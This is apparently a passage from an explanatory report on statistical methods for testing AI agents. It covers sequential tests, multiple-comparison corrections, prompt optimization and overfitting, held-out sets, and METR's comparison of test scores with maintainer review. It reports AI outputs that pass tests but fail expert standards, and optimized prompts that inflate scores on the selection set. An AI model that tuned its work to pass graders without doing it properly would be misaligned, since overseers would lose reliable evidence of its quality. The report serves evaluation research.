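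The package was tested in 7,605 trials, which cost $227 in total and covered five models and three kinds of agent. The main result is that Wald's sequential test needed 78% fewer trials than a fixed test with the same error guarantees. Every agent in that comparison passed every trial, so the sequential test stopped at trial 22 each time, while the fixed test ran for 100. The savings were nearly identical across shopping, support and coding agents because the test stops at the same point for any agent that never fails, so they don't support the paper's claim that the method generalizes.

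No pass rate fell during the trials, so the experiment couldn't show whether either test catches a real regression. The paper reports a detection power of zero for both. Experiments with planted regressions were still in preparation. The trials were also short, averaging between 106 and 561 tokens depending on the model, whereas a refund conversation involves several tool calls and replies.

AgentAssay does better on a different measure, "behavioral fingerprints", which summarize features such as the number of tokens and steps in each trial. These detected 86% of behavioral changes according to the paper's main table, but 79% according to one of its charts. An agent whose behavior has changed isn't necessarily worse, however. It may just write longer replies. The paper also claims a 100% saving from analyzing recorded trials instead of running new ones, but states that testing a new version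 still requires live runs.

Wald's mathematics supports sequential testing regardless of this experiment. But for an agent that passes 80% or 90% of its trials, the expected saving is closer to 50% than to 78%. The paper's worked example gives an average of 34 trials for an agent whose pass rate has fallen to 80%, but its formula gives about 54.

### Several comparisons at once

Comparing more versions also raises the chance of finding a difference where none exists. Mandujano Reyes (2026), in *Statistical Methods for Multiple Language Model Comparison on a Shared Evaluation*, simulated four equally good models on 400 shared questions and tested all six pairs at the 5% level. At least one pair appeared to differ in 19% of the simulations.

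The *Bonferroni correction* divides the 5% threshold by the number of comparisons, so each of the six pairs needs a p-value below 0.0083. This cut the false alarms to 4%. *Holm's method* gives the same protection and misses fewer real differences. It compares the smallest p-value with 5%/m, where m is the number of comparisons, the next smallest with 5%/(m − 1), and so on, and stops at the first one that fails. The *Benjamini–Hochberg method* is more lenient and limits the expected share of false alarms among the differences a team reports, which suits a search for leads to investigate.

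These corrections change conclusions about real models. Mandujano Reyes compared six open models on 1,497 questions. Five of the 15 pairs differed significantly before correction, and three of those still did afterward. Chandrahas reanalyzed published scores for nine models on a benchmark of 14,042 questions. After correction for all 36 pairs, three of the eight gaps between adjacent models in the ranking weren't significant. Chandrahas had only average scores, so the test was unpaired. A paired test might have found more of the gaps significant.

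If the team keeps revising a prompt and reports only the best version, it has made many comparisons, even if it tests only one of them for significance. The next section covers this case.

### New failures behind a better average

Subgroups need correction too, but they can reveal what an average hides. Suppose the shop sorted its tasks into four groups before the run:

| Group | Tasks | A passes | B passes | Gained by B | Lost by B | Exact p-value |
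|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Damaged goods | 70 | 55 | 62 | 9 | 2 | 0.065 |
| Late returns | 60 | 42 | 49 | 8 | 1 | 0.039 |
| Missing parcels | 40 | 33 | 35 | 3 | 1 | 0.63 |
| Customer can't prove identity | 30 | 30 | 22 | 0 | 8 | 0.008 |
| All tasks | 200 | 160 | 168 | 20 | 12 | 0.22 |

Under Holm's method, the smallest p-value, 0.008, is below 0.05/4 = 0.0125, so the loss on identity checks is significant. The next, 0.039, is above 0.05/3 = 0.017, so the gain on late returns isn't. After correction, the only significant difference is that B is worse at refusing strangers, even though its total score is 4 points higher.

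If B had gained 12 tasks instead of 20, both versions would score 80% and McNemar's test would give a p-value of 1, even though B would still have the same eight identity failures. The overall non-inferiority margin wouldn't catch them either, because it limits only the average loss. The shop therefore needs a separate, stricter limit for identity checks.

The team has to fix the groups in advance because almost any set of 12 failures will have something in common by chance. If it notices a pattern only after reading the transcripts, it should test that pattern on new tasks. *What Current AI Benchmarks Leave Unmeasured* (2026) handles this problem by correcting its main tests together for multiple comparisons and labeling the remaining analyses exploratory.

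A serious failure matters even if the difference between versions isn't statistically significant. One transcript in which version B refunds a stranger proves that it can do so, and repeated trials of that task will show how often it does. Ruling out such failures takes far more evidence. Even after 300 passes in 300 trials, the true failure rate could be as high as about 1.3%.

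## What happens when prompts are revised against the same suite

Version B handles damaged goods and late returns well but failed eight identity checks that A passed, so the shop's team keeps revising B's prompt and running the same 200 tasks. The revisions may well improve the agent, but the more the team tries, the less reliably the suite score predicts how the agent will treat customers.

### One round of revision

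The team starts by reading the eight failed transcripts. In each one, the customer gives an order number and B accepts it as proof of identity, probably because of a new line in its prompt, "Don't ask for information the customer has already given." The team makes version C by adding only the sentence "An order number doesn't prove who the customer is." C passes all 30 identity tasks and 175 tasks in total, compared with B's 168, so the team keeps it and turns to another group of failures. If C had scored lower, the team would have gone back to B.

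Changing one thing at a time makes the result easier to interpret. If a team made two edits at once, and one fixed six tasks while the other broke four, it would see a net gain of two and keep both edits.

Mullen and Gunderman suggest picking one recent mistake, writing a test for it, and letting a model rewrite its own prompt until the test passes, while using the other tests to check for new failures. They recommend judging changes by pass rates over batches of runs.

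Mitra and Mahmud (2026), in *Beyond Aggregate Accuracy*, tracked which tasks each rewrite fixed and broke. In one case, GPT-5 revised a prompt for deciding whether courtroom statements were hearsay, replacing a one-sentence instruction with a six-step procedure. The score on the 25 tasks used to choose between prompts rose from 19 to 24. On 49 other tasks, the new prompt fixed seven and broke six. Chance may explain a few of these changes, but probably not most. On another benchmark, rerunning an unchanged prompt changed one result out of 42, while running an edited prompt changed ten.

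In a small follow-up, Mitra and Mahmud told GPT-5 which tasks its last edit had fixed and broken. Its next edits changed 3.1 results per round instead of 5.2, but accuracy on new tasks still fell by more than 5 points, about as much as without the information.

### Removing one line at a time

An *ablation* removes one part of a system to measure what that part contributes. For a prompt, the team deletes a line, runs the suite, and restores the line before deleting the next. The line's effect is the full prompt's score minus the score without the line. The team already has one such result, because deleting C's new sentence gives version B, so that sentence's effect is 175 − 168 = 7 tasks.

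Ablating a 40-line prompt one line at a time takes 40 more runs of the suite, or 8,000 trials. With one trial per task, the team can reliably detect only effects of about 8 points or more, so most useful lines will seem to do nothing. Some useless lines may also seem to matter, since 40 comparisons produce about two false alarms at the 5% level. The team can use the first pass to find lines worth retesting with more trials.

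Overlapping lines are harder to test by deletion. If two lines both require an identity check, deleting either one changes nothing, and the team might conclude that it needs neither. The team should also try deleting related lines together. A line about gift cards will look useless if no task involves a gift card. A later section describes an ablation of the prompt for Claude Code.

### How GEPA improves a prompt

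*GEPA* (Agrawal, Tan and colleagues, 2025) automated the whole loop. The optimizer, whose name is short for Genetic-Pareto, needs a starting prompt, a grader, a limit on the number of trials, and two sets of tasks. It learns from the training tasks and uses the validation tasks to choose between prompts.

1. GEPA runs the starting prompt on every validation task and records the scores.
2. It picks a prompt to improve. At first there is only one. Later it draws at random from the prompts that have the best score on at least one validation task, after dropping redundant ones. Prompts that lead on more tasks are more likely to be drawn.
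3. It runs that prompt on a few training tasks and collects the transcripts, scores and written feedback, such as error messages or failed criteria.
4. A language model reads this material, works out what went wrong and writes a new prompt.
5. GEPA runs the new prompt on the same few tasks and discards it if the score hasn't improved.
6. If the score has improved, GEPA runs the new prompt on all the validation tasks and adds it to the pool.
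7. GEPA repeats steps 2 to 6 until it runs out of trials, then returns the prompt with the highest average validation score.

Step 2 keeps a prompt that is best at refusing strangers in the pool, even if another prompt has a higher total score. On four benchmarks with the model Qwen3 8B, this method gained 12.4 points on average, compared with 6.1 points for always improving the current best prompt.

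Agrawal and colleagues then scored the final prompts on test tasks that GEPA hadn't used. These are the results for GPT-4.1 Mini:

| Benchmark | Training, validation and test tasks | Starting prompt | GEPA's prompt |
|---|---|---|---|
| HotpotQA (questions that need several documents) | 150, 300, 300 | 38.0% | 69.0% |
| HoVer (fact-checking) | 150, 300, 300 | 46.3% | 51.7% |
| IFBench (following precise instructions) | 150, 300, 294 | 47.8% | 52.7% |
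| AIME 2025 (competition mathematics) | 45, 45, 30 | 49.3% | 59.3% |
| LiveBench-Math | about 123 each | 58.2% | 64.1% |
| PUPA (hiding private details from an outside model) | 111, 111, 221 | 78.6% | 94.5% |
| Average | | 53.0% | 65.2% |

The AIME gain is three questions out of 30, so it is weak evidence by itself. IFBench is the hardest test of generalization, because its test tasks contain kinds of instruction that the training tasks don't. GEPA gained 4.9 points there with GPT-4.1 Mini but only 1.7 with Qwen3 8B. A variant that also merges prompts lowered Qwen's score from 36.9% to 28.2%.

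### Agents that rewrite their scaffolds

*Agentic Harness Engineering* (Lin, Liu and colleagues, 2026) extended the loop from prompts to whole scaffolds. The initial scaffold's only tool was a command line. After each run, an agent read analyses of the transcripts and edited the scaffold's prompt, tools, memory and other parts. The agent couldn't change the grader or switch models. For each edit, it had to predict which tasks would start passing and which might start failing. The system checked these predictions in the next run and reversed edits that hadn't worked.

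Over ten rounds, an agent tuned GPT-5.4's scaffold on the 89 tasks of Terminal-Bench 2, raising pass@1 on those tasks from 69.7% to 77.0%. On the 500 tasks of SWE-bench Verified, which the agent hadn't used for tuning, the score rose only from 75.2% to 75.6%, or two tasks, though the new scaffold used 12% fewer tokens. Three models from other companies gained 5.1 to 10.1 points with the new scaffold on the same 89 Terminal-Bench 2 tasks, which is evidence that it works with other models but not that it works on other tasks.

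The agent predicted 51% of the tasks that its edits fixed but only 11% of the tasks they broke, so a team using such an agent still needs a regression suite.

Lin and colleagues also added one revised part at a time to the original scaffold. The new memory raised the score by 5.6 points, the tools by 3.3 and the control code by 2.2, while the new prompt lowered it by 2.3. The three gains add up to 11.1 points, but the complete revised scaffold gained only 7.3. Lin and colleagues think several parts make the agent recheck its work, so together they waste steps. However, the changes from single parts are differences of only two to five tasks, and some may be due to luck.

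In *Rethinking the Evaluation of Harness Evolution for Agents*, Wang, Zhu and colleagues (2026) repeated the experiment on a corrected version of the benchmark with separate tasks for tuning and testing. They revised the scaffold on 45 tasks, chose the best revision on 10 and tested it on the remaining 34, where the average score stayed about the same. They also compared scaffold revision with making five attempts at each task and letting the model pick its best answer. Across three models, the five attempts raised the average from 68.2% to 72.3%, while five rounds of revision without test results left it at 67.4%. Repeated attempts add to the cost of every task, though, while a better scaffold would cost extra only once.

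Other studies report more favorable results. In *Self-Harness* (2026), an agent's edits to its own scaffold had to pass regression tests, and pass rates on held-out tasks rose for all nine combinations of three models and three benchmarks. *HarnessBank* (2026) scored each winning scaffold once on tasks the agent had never seen and found six statistically significant gains. The open-weight models in *Self-Harness* are weaker than the models Wang and colleagues used (Claude Opus 4.6 and GPT-5.4), so a better scaffold may have helped them more.

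### Why the winner's score is too high

A prompt can overfit a test suite even though rewriting it doesn't train the model. *A Methodological Guide on Using Large Language Models for Reproducible Text Annotation* (2026) explains that choosing a prompt and reporting its score on the same data makes the score too high.

Suppose the team writes 20 equally good prompts, and each score has an independent random error with a standard deviation of 2 points. The largest of 20 such errors averages 1.87 standard deviations, so the winning prompt appears about 3.7 points better than it is.

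Real prompts differ in quality. In the model that Hu and Tang (2026) use in *The Winner's Curse in LLM Self-Improvement Loops*, the average overstatement is:

overstatement = κ × e² / √(s² + e²)

Here e is the standard deviation of the random errors, s is the standard deviation of the prompts' true quality, and κ depends on the number of prompts (1.03 for 4, 1.77 for 16 and 1.87 for 20). If s and e are both 2 points, the best of 20 prompts appears 5.3 points better than the average prompt but is really 2.6 points better, so half of its apparent lead is due to random error.

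As in a paired comparison, errors that all the prompts share cancel out, so the e in the formula covers only the errors that differ between prompts.

Revising one prompt repeatedly causes the same problem. A revision that is truly 2 points worse, measured with a standard error of 2 points, will look better 16% of the time. When it does, the team will keep it and record an average gain of about 1 point.

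Hu and Tang measured the effect by having small Qwen models rewrite their own instructions for up to 20 rounds. Each round produced four rewrites, and the best replaced the current instruction if it scored higher. After the first round, only 4% to 39% of rewrites were real improvements, depending on the setting. With 16 tasks for choosing between rewrites, the final instruction scored 13 to 20 points higher on those tasks than on 600 unused ones. With 256 tasks, the gap was 1 to 5 points.

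Stricter rules for accepting a rewrite didn't produce better final instructions, possibly because luck can also inflate the current instruction's score and make it harder to replace. If the current instruction scores 90% but its true success rate is 80%, a rewrite with a true rate of 85% will usually lose unless it also gets lucky on the same tasks.

### How much of the gain carries over

Lumer, Sen and colleagues (2026), in *Reflective Prompt Optimization of a Deep-Research Agent*, used GEPA to optimize the prompts of an agent that writes reports with citations. They had 24 training tasks, 24 validation tasks and 500 test tasks on different topics. On a scale from 0 to 1, GEPA's best prompt raised the score by 0.202 on the validation tasks and 0.079 on the test tasks. One repeat gained 0.290 on validation and 0.130 on the test, and the other gained 0.147 and 0.112. GEPA improved the agent's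 test score in all three runs, but the validation gains poorly predicted the size of the test gains.

Nearly half of the winning prompt consisted of training questions with their answers. GEPA's standard instructions tell the model to include niche facts about the task, so this isn't surprising. But these answers can't explain the inflated validation score, because the validation questions were about other topics. Even on the training questions, the prompt gained only 0.090. Lumer and colleagues attribute the inflated score mostly to choosing a winner on 24 tasks with a noisy LLM judge.

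A prompt's score on a small set can also be a poor guide to its score on new examples. In *More Debate, Same Evidence* (2026), two prompts each got 16 of 24 development examples right but differed by 8.3 points on 120 new ones. *MAGE* (2026) reports that prompts GEPA had tuned on 30 examples scored 34.0% on a 50-question test, while the original scored 62.4%. Mitra and Mahmud's results were less extreme, with an average gain of 7.9 points on the validation tasks and 5.2 on the test tasks in 17 runs that produced a new prompt.

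Letting an optimizer see the test tasks inflates the score far more than choosing between prompts on a small set does. In a separate hearsay experiment by Mitra and Mahmud, optimization raised a prompt's score from 68.8% to 73.4% on 64 test tasks that the optimizer hadn't seen. When they gave the optimizer those same tasks as feedback, the score reached 95.3%.

Held-out tasks from the same source can also miss a narrower kind of overfitting. *TextReg* (2026) describes prompts that grow long as they accumulate instructions for particular examples. These prompts may still do well on similar tasks but get worse on harder variants. For the shop, a harder variant might be a customer asking about two orders at once.

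Evidence is mixed on whether optimized prompts still help when the model changes. *Why Prompt Optimization Works, and Why It Sometimes Doesn't* (2026) finds that they often lose their advantage on another benchmark or model. But Agrawal and colleagues found that prompts tuned for Qwen3 8B raised GPT-4.1 Mini's average score by 9.0 points, about three quarters of the 12.2-point gain from tuning for GPT-4.1 Mini directly.

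The gain could also depend on the judge, since an optimizer may learn what one judge scores highly. Lumer and colleagues rescored 12 tasks with a judge from a different company, and the gain was 0.129 instead of 0.069. This is reassuring, but 12 tasks are too few to rule out a moderate bias.

### Protecting a held-out set

The shop has now used all 200 tasks for revisions, so these are its *development set*. To estimate how good the final version is, the team needs a *held-out set* of tasks not used in those revisions. Suppose the support managers write 100 new tasks. Variants of one scenario have to be in the same set, or the team could tune the prompt on a task about a cracked kettle and then test it on a nearly identical one.

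After the last revision, the team freezes the prompt and runs both it and version A once on the held-out set. This removes the selection bias but not the ordinary uncertainty. With one trial per task and the variance from the earlier comparison, the standard error of the difference would be about 4 points. Hu and Tang similarly found that testing on 64 unused tasks removed the average bias from a reported gain, but single estimates were still off by about 6 points.

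A team that gets a disappointing result on the held-out set may revise the prompt and test again. Each retest makes the held-out set more like a second development set. Reading the failed transcripts speeds this up, because the team can then write a prompt line for each failure. Testing 20 finalists on the held-out set and picking the best recreates the selection problem.

The simplest remedy is to move used held-out tasks into the development set and write new ones from recent customer conversations, though writing them takes experts' time. The team can make each held-out set last longer by limiting access to it. For example, a colleague outside the team could keep the tasks, return only a total score, and log every request.

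In 2015, Dwork and colleagues proposed a stricter form of limited access, the *reusable holdout*. A program compares a version's development score with its held-out score. If the two differ by less than a threshold, it returns the development score, so the team learns almost nothing new about the held-out tasks. Otherwise, it returns the held-out score with random noise added. For example, with a threshold of about 4 points, scores of 88% and 87% would return 88%, while scores of 92% and 84% would return something near 84%. The program also varies the threshold at random and stops answering after a set number of large differences. The method works best with thousands of examples. With 100 tasks, enough noise to protect the held-out set would probably hide a gain of a few points.

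A team can also correct the score statistically. *Towards Reliable LLM Evaluation* (2026) does this for a fixed shortlist of prompts by repeatedly splitting the tasks, using some to select a prompt and others to score it. The method's average error was below 0.1 points in the paper's comparison.

### When tuning to the suite is sound

Anthropic points out that two engineers can read the same specification differently, and that writing the tests settles what the agent should do. If the suite encodes the product's requirements, tuning the agent to pass it is ordinary development.

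Revising against the same suite works best if the tests check a requirement completely. In *AutoHarness*, Lou, Lázaro-Gredilla and colleagues (2026) had Gemini 2.5 Flash write code to stop itself from making illegal moves in text games. The games reported which moves were illegal, and Flash revised the code until it blocked all illegal moves in 145 games. With this code, Flash outperformed the larger Gemini 2.5 Pro.

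Tuning a prompt against the test suite is also sound if the test tasks are the actual work, because the prompt doesn't have to help with any other tasks. Agrawal and colleagues deliberately let GEPA overfit to 35 programming tasks whose goal was faster code for graphics chips. The share of tasks on which GPT-4o's code beat the standard version rose from near zero to over 20%.

The refund agent has both kinds of requirement. The rule that no refund may come before a successful identity check is exact, so the team could enforce it in the scaffold's code and test that code directly. The agent must also recognize whether a customer's story fits the refund policy. Customers can describe their problems in endless ways, and the suite contains only a sample. The team can still use that sample to improve the prompt, but it needs new tasks to estimate how often the agent judges such stories correctly.

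## How automated scores compare with expert review

A held-out set shows whether version C's gains carry over to new tasks, but the same graders score it. If they miss something a support manager would object to, the held-out score will be too high as well. Comparing automated scores with experts' verdicts on the same work can reveal this. The comparison checks both the level of the scores and how they rank versions, and either can be right when the other is wrong. The level is right if 84% on the suite means experts would accept about 84% of the work. The ranking is right if experts would also prefer the higher-scoring version.

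### METR's study of code that passed its tests

A task in SWE-bench Verified counts as solved if the change passes the project's tests. The projects themselves are stricter because a maintainer, one of the people responsible for the project, reads each proposed change and decides whether to merge it. In March 2026 METR published a study of how much the two standards differ.

METR hired four active maintainers from three of the benchmark's projects (scikit-learn, Sphinx and pytest). They reviewed 296 changes that five AI models had written for 95 of the 500 tasks. The models ranged from an early Claude 3.5 Sonnet to GPT-5 and Claude Sonnet 4.5. Of these changes, 265 had passed the tests. The main analysis uses only the reviews of those 265 and counts every change that failed the tests as rejected.

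The maintainers also reviewed 47 of the original human-written changes behind the benchmark's tasks, and METR didn't tell them who or what had written any change. Knowing the source could have biased their reviews. *Who Pays the Review Cost?* (2026) surveyed code reviewers and found that they were less willing to accept AI-written changes without further explanation than human-written ones, even when both had passed automated checks. The survey always asked about the human change first, so it may exaggerate the difference. METR's maintainers could still have guessed the source of some changes from their style, or remembered a human change from when the project merged it.

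On average, the maintainers' acceptance rate was 34.9 percentage points below the automated score, with a standard error of 2.2. But the maintainers accepted only 68% of the 47 human changes, all of which the projects had already merged. METR therefore divided each model's acceptance rate by 0.68, so a model with a rate of 34% gets an adjusted score of 50%. The automated score needs no adjustment because all the human changes pass the tests. After the adjustment, the gap is 24.2 points, with a standard error of 2.7. The two gaps imply that the average model passed the tests on about 58% of tasks and satisfied the maintainers on about 23%, or 33.5% after the adjustment.

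This is the Rogan–Gladen correction again, with the maintainers as the imperfect test. It assumes that maintainers accept 68% of good changes, whoever wrote them, and never accept a bad one. If they accepted 10% of bad changes, an acceptance rate of 34% would mean that 41% of the changes were good, not 50%, and the gap would be wider. The 68% figure is uncertain by about 13 points either way, and METR's standard error does not include that uncertainty. If the true figure were 55%, the average gap would still be about 16 points.

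The maintainers rated the human changes as 90% of the way to being mergeable on average, so many of their rejections were probably about finishing touches. METR still found an unadjusted gap of 23.8 points under a more lenient standard that accepted any change rated above 80%.

### Why maintainers rejected working code

Maintainers gave three main reasons for rejecting changes that had passed the tests. Some changes didn't fix the problem properly, some broke other code, and some were poorly written, for example because they were verbose or ignored the project's conventions. Better tests could catch the first two faults, but the tests weren't designed to measure code quality.

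The mix of reasons for rejection varied by model. Claude Opus 4 had a barely higher acceptance rate than Claude 3.7 Sonnet, but more of its changes passed the tests and were rejected only for quality. Claude Sonnet 4.5 improved mostly on quality. GPT-5 wrote substantially lower-quality code than the Anthropic models.

The opposite error, in which the tests reject a valid fix, seems to be rarer. Maintainers reviewed 31 changes that had failed the tests, covering 27 tasks, and found valid fixes for only one task, though METR didn't choose the sample at random. OpenAI's audit of the same benchmark found far more faulty tests, but it covered only tasks that a strong model kept failing.

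The evidence that the benchmark also exaggerates progress is weak. The automated score rose 9.6 points a year faster than the adjusted acceptance rate, but the standard error was 5.5, so the difference isn't significant at the 5% level. The difference shrank to 4.1 points, with a standard error of 12.1, when METR included only models that were the best available at their release. In scikit-learn, the adjusted acceptance rate rose faster than the automated score.

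METR doesn't claim that agents can't satisfy maintainers, because the agents had one attempt and no feedback, whereas a human developer usually revises a change after review. Better instructions might fix many of the problems. The review also wasn't fully realistic, since maintainers worked on old issues without their usual automated checks. METR asked them to ignore missing tests, which favored the agents. METR doesn't argue against using benchmarks to compare models. The newest model in the study is now more than a year old, so the 24-point gap shouldn't be applied to current agents.

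One response is to build the maintainers' standard into the grader. Epoch AI's *FrontierCode 1.1* describes a benchmark that combines hidden tests with a maintainer-written rubric covering behavior, style and project conventions. Cognition, which made the benchmark, reports in *Introducing FrontierCode* that the developers who built the tasks spent more than 40 hours on each.

### The smaller study of August 2025

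METR had found a similar gap the year before. In its *Research Update*, an agent running Claude 3.7 Sonnet attempted 18 tasks from two large open-source projects and passed the tests 38% of the time. METR staff then reviewed one attempt at each of 15 tasks. Four of the 15 had passed the tests, and none was usable as submitted.

All four lacked adequate tests of their own, three had inadequate documentation, and one had a fault in its core functionality that the project's tests had missed. METR estimated that a person would need an average of 26 minutes to fix each one. Across all 15, the average estimate was 42 minutes, compared with the 1.3 hours the original developers had spent on an average task.

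Four rejections out of four is thin evidence about the exact rate. If half of all passing changes were usable, four in a row would still be unusable one time in 16. The designs also differ in ways that make the later study more reliable:

| | August 2025 | March 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Tasks | 18 | 95 |
| Models | 1 | 5 |
| AI-written changes reviewed | 15 | 296 |
| Reviewers | METR's staff | Project maintainers |
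| Reviewers told that AI wrote the code | Yes | No |
| Human changes reviewed for comparison | None | 47 |
| Missing tests count against a change | Yes | No |
| Average size of the human solution | Over 500 lines | About 17 lines |

### How often experts agree with one another

Experts disagreed in OpenAI's audit of SWE-Bench Pro, and they also disagree outside coding. For OpenAI's *GDPval* (Patwardhan, Dias and colleagues, 2025), professionals in 44 occupations compared finished pieces of work, such as spreadsheets and slide decks, without knowing who or what had made them. They agreed with one another 71% of the time, and an automated grader agreed with them 66% of the time. The grader was therefore 5 percentage points short of the agreement between professionals, a much smaller gap than the 34 points between its score and 100%.

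Agreement was lower still when Hwang, Naik and colleagues (2026), in *Deep Research, Shallow Evaluation*, had computer scientists rank research reports written by AI systems. The experts agreed with each other on 55.0% of pairs, and the automated score agreed with them on 51.6%. Much of the experts' disagreement came from cases where one declared a tie and the other didn't. Giving half credit for those cases would raise their agreement to 82.9%.

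Agreement is far higher on narrower questions. In *MKA* (2026), a benchmark of professional tasks, people checked specific pass/fail criteria and agreed 99.8% of the time, while an automated grader agreed with them 96.2% of the time. Two support managers would rarely disagree about whether a reply states the refund amount, but they would often disagree about which of two polite replies is better. However, high agreement doesn't show that the criteria cover everything that matters.

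Sometimes an LLM judge agrees with experts more than they agree with each other. In *Legal Research Bench* (Drozdov, Chen and colleagues, 2026), three attorneys scored 341 rubric items with 83.4% agreement, and the chosen judge agreed with their majority verdict on 87.4%. This doesn't make the judge better than an attorney, because a majority of three evens out individual differences and is therefore easier to agree with than another individual. *IHBench* (2026) attributes the same pattern in tests of voice agents to one fixed judge being more consistent than a pool of about 30 annotators.

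### Whether the level is right

Automated scores are often too high or too low. In *Do Large Language Models Know Colombian Law?* (2026), an LLM judge rated 8.8% of answers as useful to a practicing lawyer. A legal expert with two student assistants, working from the same text, rated 41.8% as useful.

A judge can also be too harsh on one kind of work and too lenient on another. Buckley, Kanjee and colleagues (2026), in *Scaling Clinical Judgment to Evaluate Medical AI*, compared LLM judges with physicians on several sets of medical cases. On published cases from the *New England Journal of Medicine*, Claude Opus 4.6 gave an average score of 71%, compared with 88% from physicians. On emergency-department cases it gave 82%, compared with 78% from physicians, so no single correction would fix both.

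The agreement rate doesn't show whether a judge's errors are mostly wrong passes or wrong failures. Drozdov and colleagues tested three judges that agreed with the attorneys 86.5% to 87.4% of the time. The attorneys passed 67.7% of the rubric items. One judge passed 66.3%, while the other two passed about 61%, because most of their mistakes were wrong failures. Drozdov and colleagues chose the first judge partly for that reason.

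*LLM-as-a-Judge for Voice-Agent Evaluation* (Singh, Purwar and Srivastava, 2026), from the software company Sprinklr, is the study closest to the shop's situation. Three people and two LLM judges scored 242 customer-support conversations. Of the 120 retail conversations, 98 were about returns, exchanges, order changes or cancellations. One measure was whether the agent achieved the customer's goal despite speech recognition errors. On retail conversations, the LLM judges' scores for this measure were 1.5 to 2.6 times as high as those of the annotator the study used as its reference.

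But the annotators didn't agree with each other on the level of the scores either. For one retail configuration, their scores on that measure were 0.20, 0.26 and 0.65 out of 1. A team that compared its judge with only the third annotator would have concluded that the judge was too strict.

### Whether the ranking is right

Automated scores are more reliable for ranking versions than for measuring how good each one is, because scoring every version 10 points too low doesn't change their order. The Colombian judge and the human team broadly agreed on the ranking of 15 models despite their 33-point difference. In *LifeSearch* (2026), people and an automated rubric ranked seven research agents on 30 tasks. The two rankings had the same top four in the same order and differed only in the bottom three.

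Averaging scores also helps, because some errors on individual answers cancel out. *LegalScope* (2026) compared automated scores with two lawyers' scores on Chinese legal cases. The correlation was 0.31 for individual answers but 0.70 for the models' averages. The two lawyers' averages correlated with each other at 0.84. The automated score is therefore much more useful for choosing a model than for deciding whether a particular answer is sound.

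Most of these studies compare different models, which can vary widely, whereas the shop wants to compare versions of one agent. *MedEvoEval* (Zhang, 2026) is closer to this case because it tested a simulated doctor with and without a memory of earlier cases. Two physicians and an automatic scorer graded the same 80 outputs. All three agreed on the direction of all six comparisons between the agent with memory and without it, and of 21 out of 24 comparisons overall. Each group had only 4 to 22 outputs, so the results show that the scorers agreed on these samples, but not that memory reliably helps.

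Rankings are most at risk when versions differ in something the graders don't measure. METR's March data may contain an example. METR estimated the task length, in human working time, at which each model succeeds half the time. GPT-5 ranked second of the five models, at 39 minutes, when success was judged by tests, but tied for last, at 2 minutes, when it was judged by maintainers. These estimates are rough because SWE-bench tasks don't vary much in length, but the drop is consistent with GPT-5's weaker code quality.

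*AgenticFinBench* (2026) provides more direct evidence from finance. It scored answers with an ordinary rubric and with a second method that also penalized unsupported claims. The rubric evidently missed something experts cared about, because when the two methods ranked a pair of answers in opposite orders, experts agreed with the second method 66.1% of the time and with the rubric 19.9% of the time.

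The same could happen at the shop. Version A passes 160 of the 200 tasks and version C passes 175. If managers accept 90% of each version's passes, A has 144 acceptable trials and C has about 158, so C still leads. But suppose C has become so insistent on proof of identity that it sounds accusing, a fault no grader checks for. If the managers accept 90% of A's passes but only 80% of C's, A has 144 acceptable trials and C has 140.

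Expert reviewers sometimes disagree about which version is better. When Sprinklr's retail agent received a fixed description of the customer, its goal-achievement score fell from 0.29 to 0.20 according to one annotator and rose from 0.25 to 0.65 according to another. The third annotator gave both configurations the same score.

### Costs and strengths

Expert review is slow. The annotators in Singh and colleagues' study needed 24 to 36 minutes per conversation, partly because they traced speech-recognition errors. At that rate, the shop's managers would need about 100 hours to review one version's 200 trials. Hwang and colleagues' experts took 45 to 50 minutes to rank three reports, at an average of $31 an hour, or about $25 per ranking. A GDPval comparison took over an hour, and OpenAI collected nine for each of 220 tasks, or roughly 2,000 hours of work for every model. Patwardhan and colleagues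 offer GDPval's automated grader as a cheaper option but don't consider it a full substitute for expert review.

| | Automated scoring | Expert review |
|---|---|---|
| Cost | Mostly in writing and checking the graders | Recurs with every version |
| Speed | Fast enough to use after every prompt edit | Days or weeks for a whole suite |
| Consistency | High, but mistakes repeat too | Depends on the reviewer and the question |
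| Coverage | Every trial, including repeats | Usually a sample |
| Unforeseen faults | Misses whatever the criteria leave out | Can notice anything, but not reliably |

Experts can also score examples used to train an automated judge. Buckley and colleagues trained a small model on physicians' scores for 2 to 46 cases per task, which raised its agreement with physicians by 4 to 15 points. The model then reproduced the main findings of five published studies without any new human grading. A judge trained this way also learns its experts' scoring habits, including any leniency.

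Inexpensive automated grading also allowed Buckley and colleagues to give GPT-5 medical cases a few words at a time and score thousands of responses. On four of five treatment questions, the model earned at least 80% of the available points after seeing only the first 50 tokens of the case. The researchers suspect that the rubrics may reward good guesses. Physicians who graded only responses to complete cases would have had little chance to notice this flaw.

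People are still needed to find faults that nobody wrote a criterion for. Expert testers raised such a concern before a 2025 update to GPT-4o, as the next section describes. *Logarithmic Scores, Power-Law Discoveries* (2026) used AI agents to hold test conversations with a system and then judge it. The agents' scores differed from people's by about as much as people's scores differed from one another, but each group found problems the other missed.

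An automated judge can miss serious faults even when a criterion covers them and its overall agreement with experts is high. In *BIABench* (2026), which tests agents on analyzing microscope images, an LLM judge and a cell biologist agreed on 97% of critical requirements. The biologist found only eight failures among 221 such requirements, and the judge caught four of them.

The shop's managers should therefore read some trials that passed, not just the failures. If they choose these at random, they can also estimate how far off the automated score is. Adding trials that look risky, such as those where a customer can't prove who they are, is a better way to find faults but would distort that estimate. Even if the managers read 60 randomly chosen passing trials and find no serious fault, up to about 5% of all passing trials could still have one.

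## How test results are used in release decisions

Version C passes 175 of the shop's 200 development tasks, compared with 160 for version A. Suppose C also does better on the held-out tasks, and the managers find no serious fault in the transcripts they read. The team still has to decide whether to let C handle real refunds, and how to limit the damage if the tests missed something.

### From a proposed change to full use

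A new version usually goes through several stages, from checks that run in minutes to tests on real customers that can take weeks.

| Stage | What it can detect | What it tends to miss |
|---|---|---|
| Quick checks on every change | Crashes, malformed tool calls, tasks that have stopped working | Small losses of quality |
| Full suite with repeated trials | Losses on known kinds of request | Faults that no task or grader covers |
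| Transcript review | Faults that nobody wrote a criterion for | Rare faults |
| Limited rollout | Unexpected requests, faults in live systems | Harm that customers don't notice or report |
| A/B test | Changes in what customers do | Harm outside the chosen measures, or after the test ends |
| Monitoring after release | Gradual changes in requests, policies or the model | Nothing in principle, but customers meet the fault first |

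The last resort is a *rollback*, which returns customers to the previous version.

The quick checks usually run whenever a developer proposes a change. In *Use your eval as a CI gate with Agents CLI*, Secchi (2026) describes a Google Cloud tool that runs an agent on a set of prompts and blocks the change if the average score on a measure falls below a threshold, such as 4 out of 5. Secchi wants this check because a one-line edit to an agent's instructions can make its answers worse while ordinary software tests still pass.

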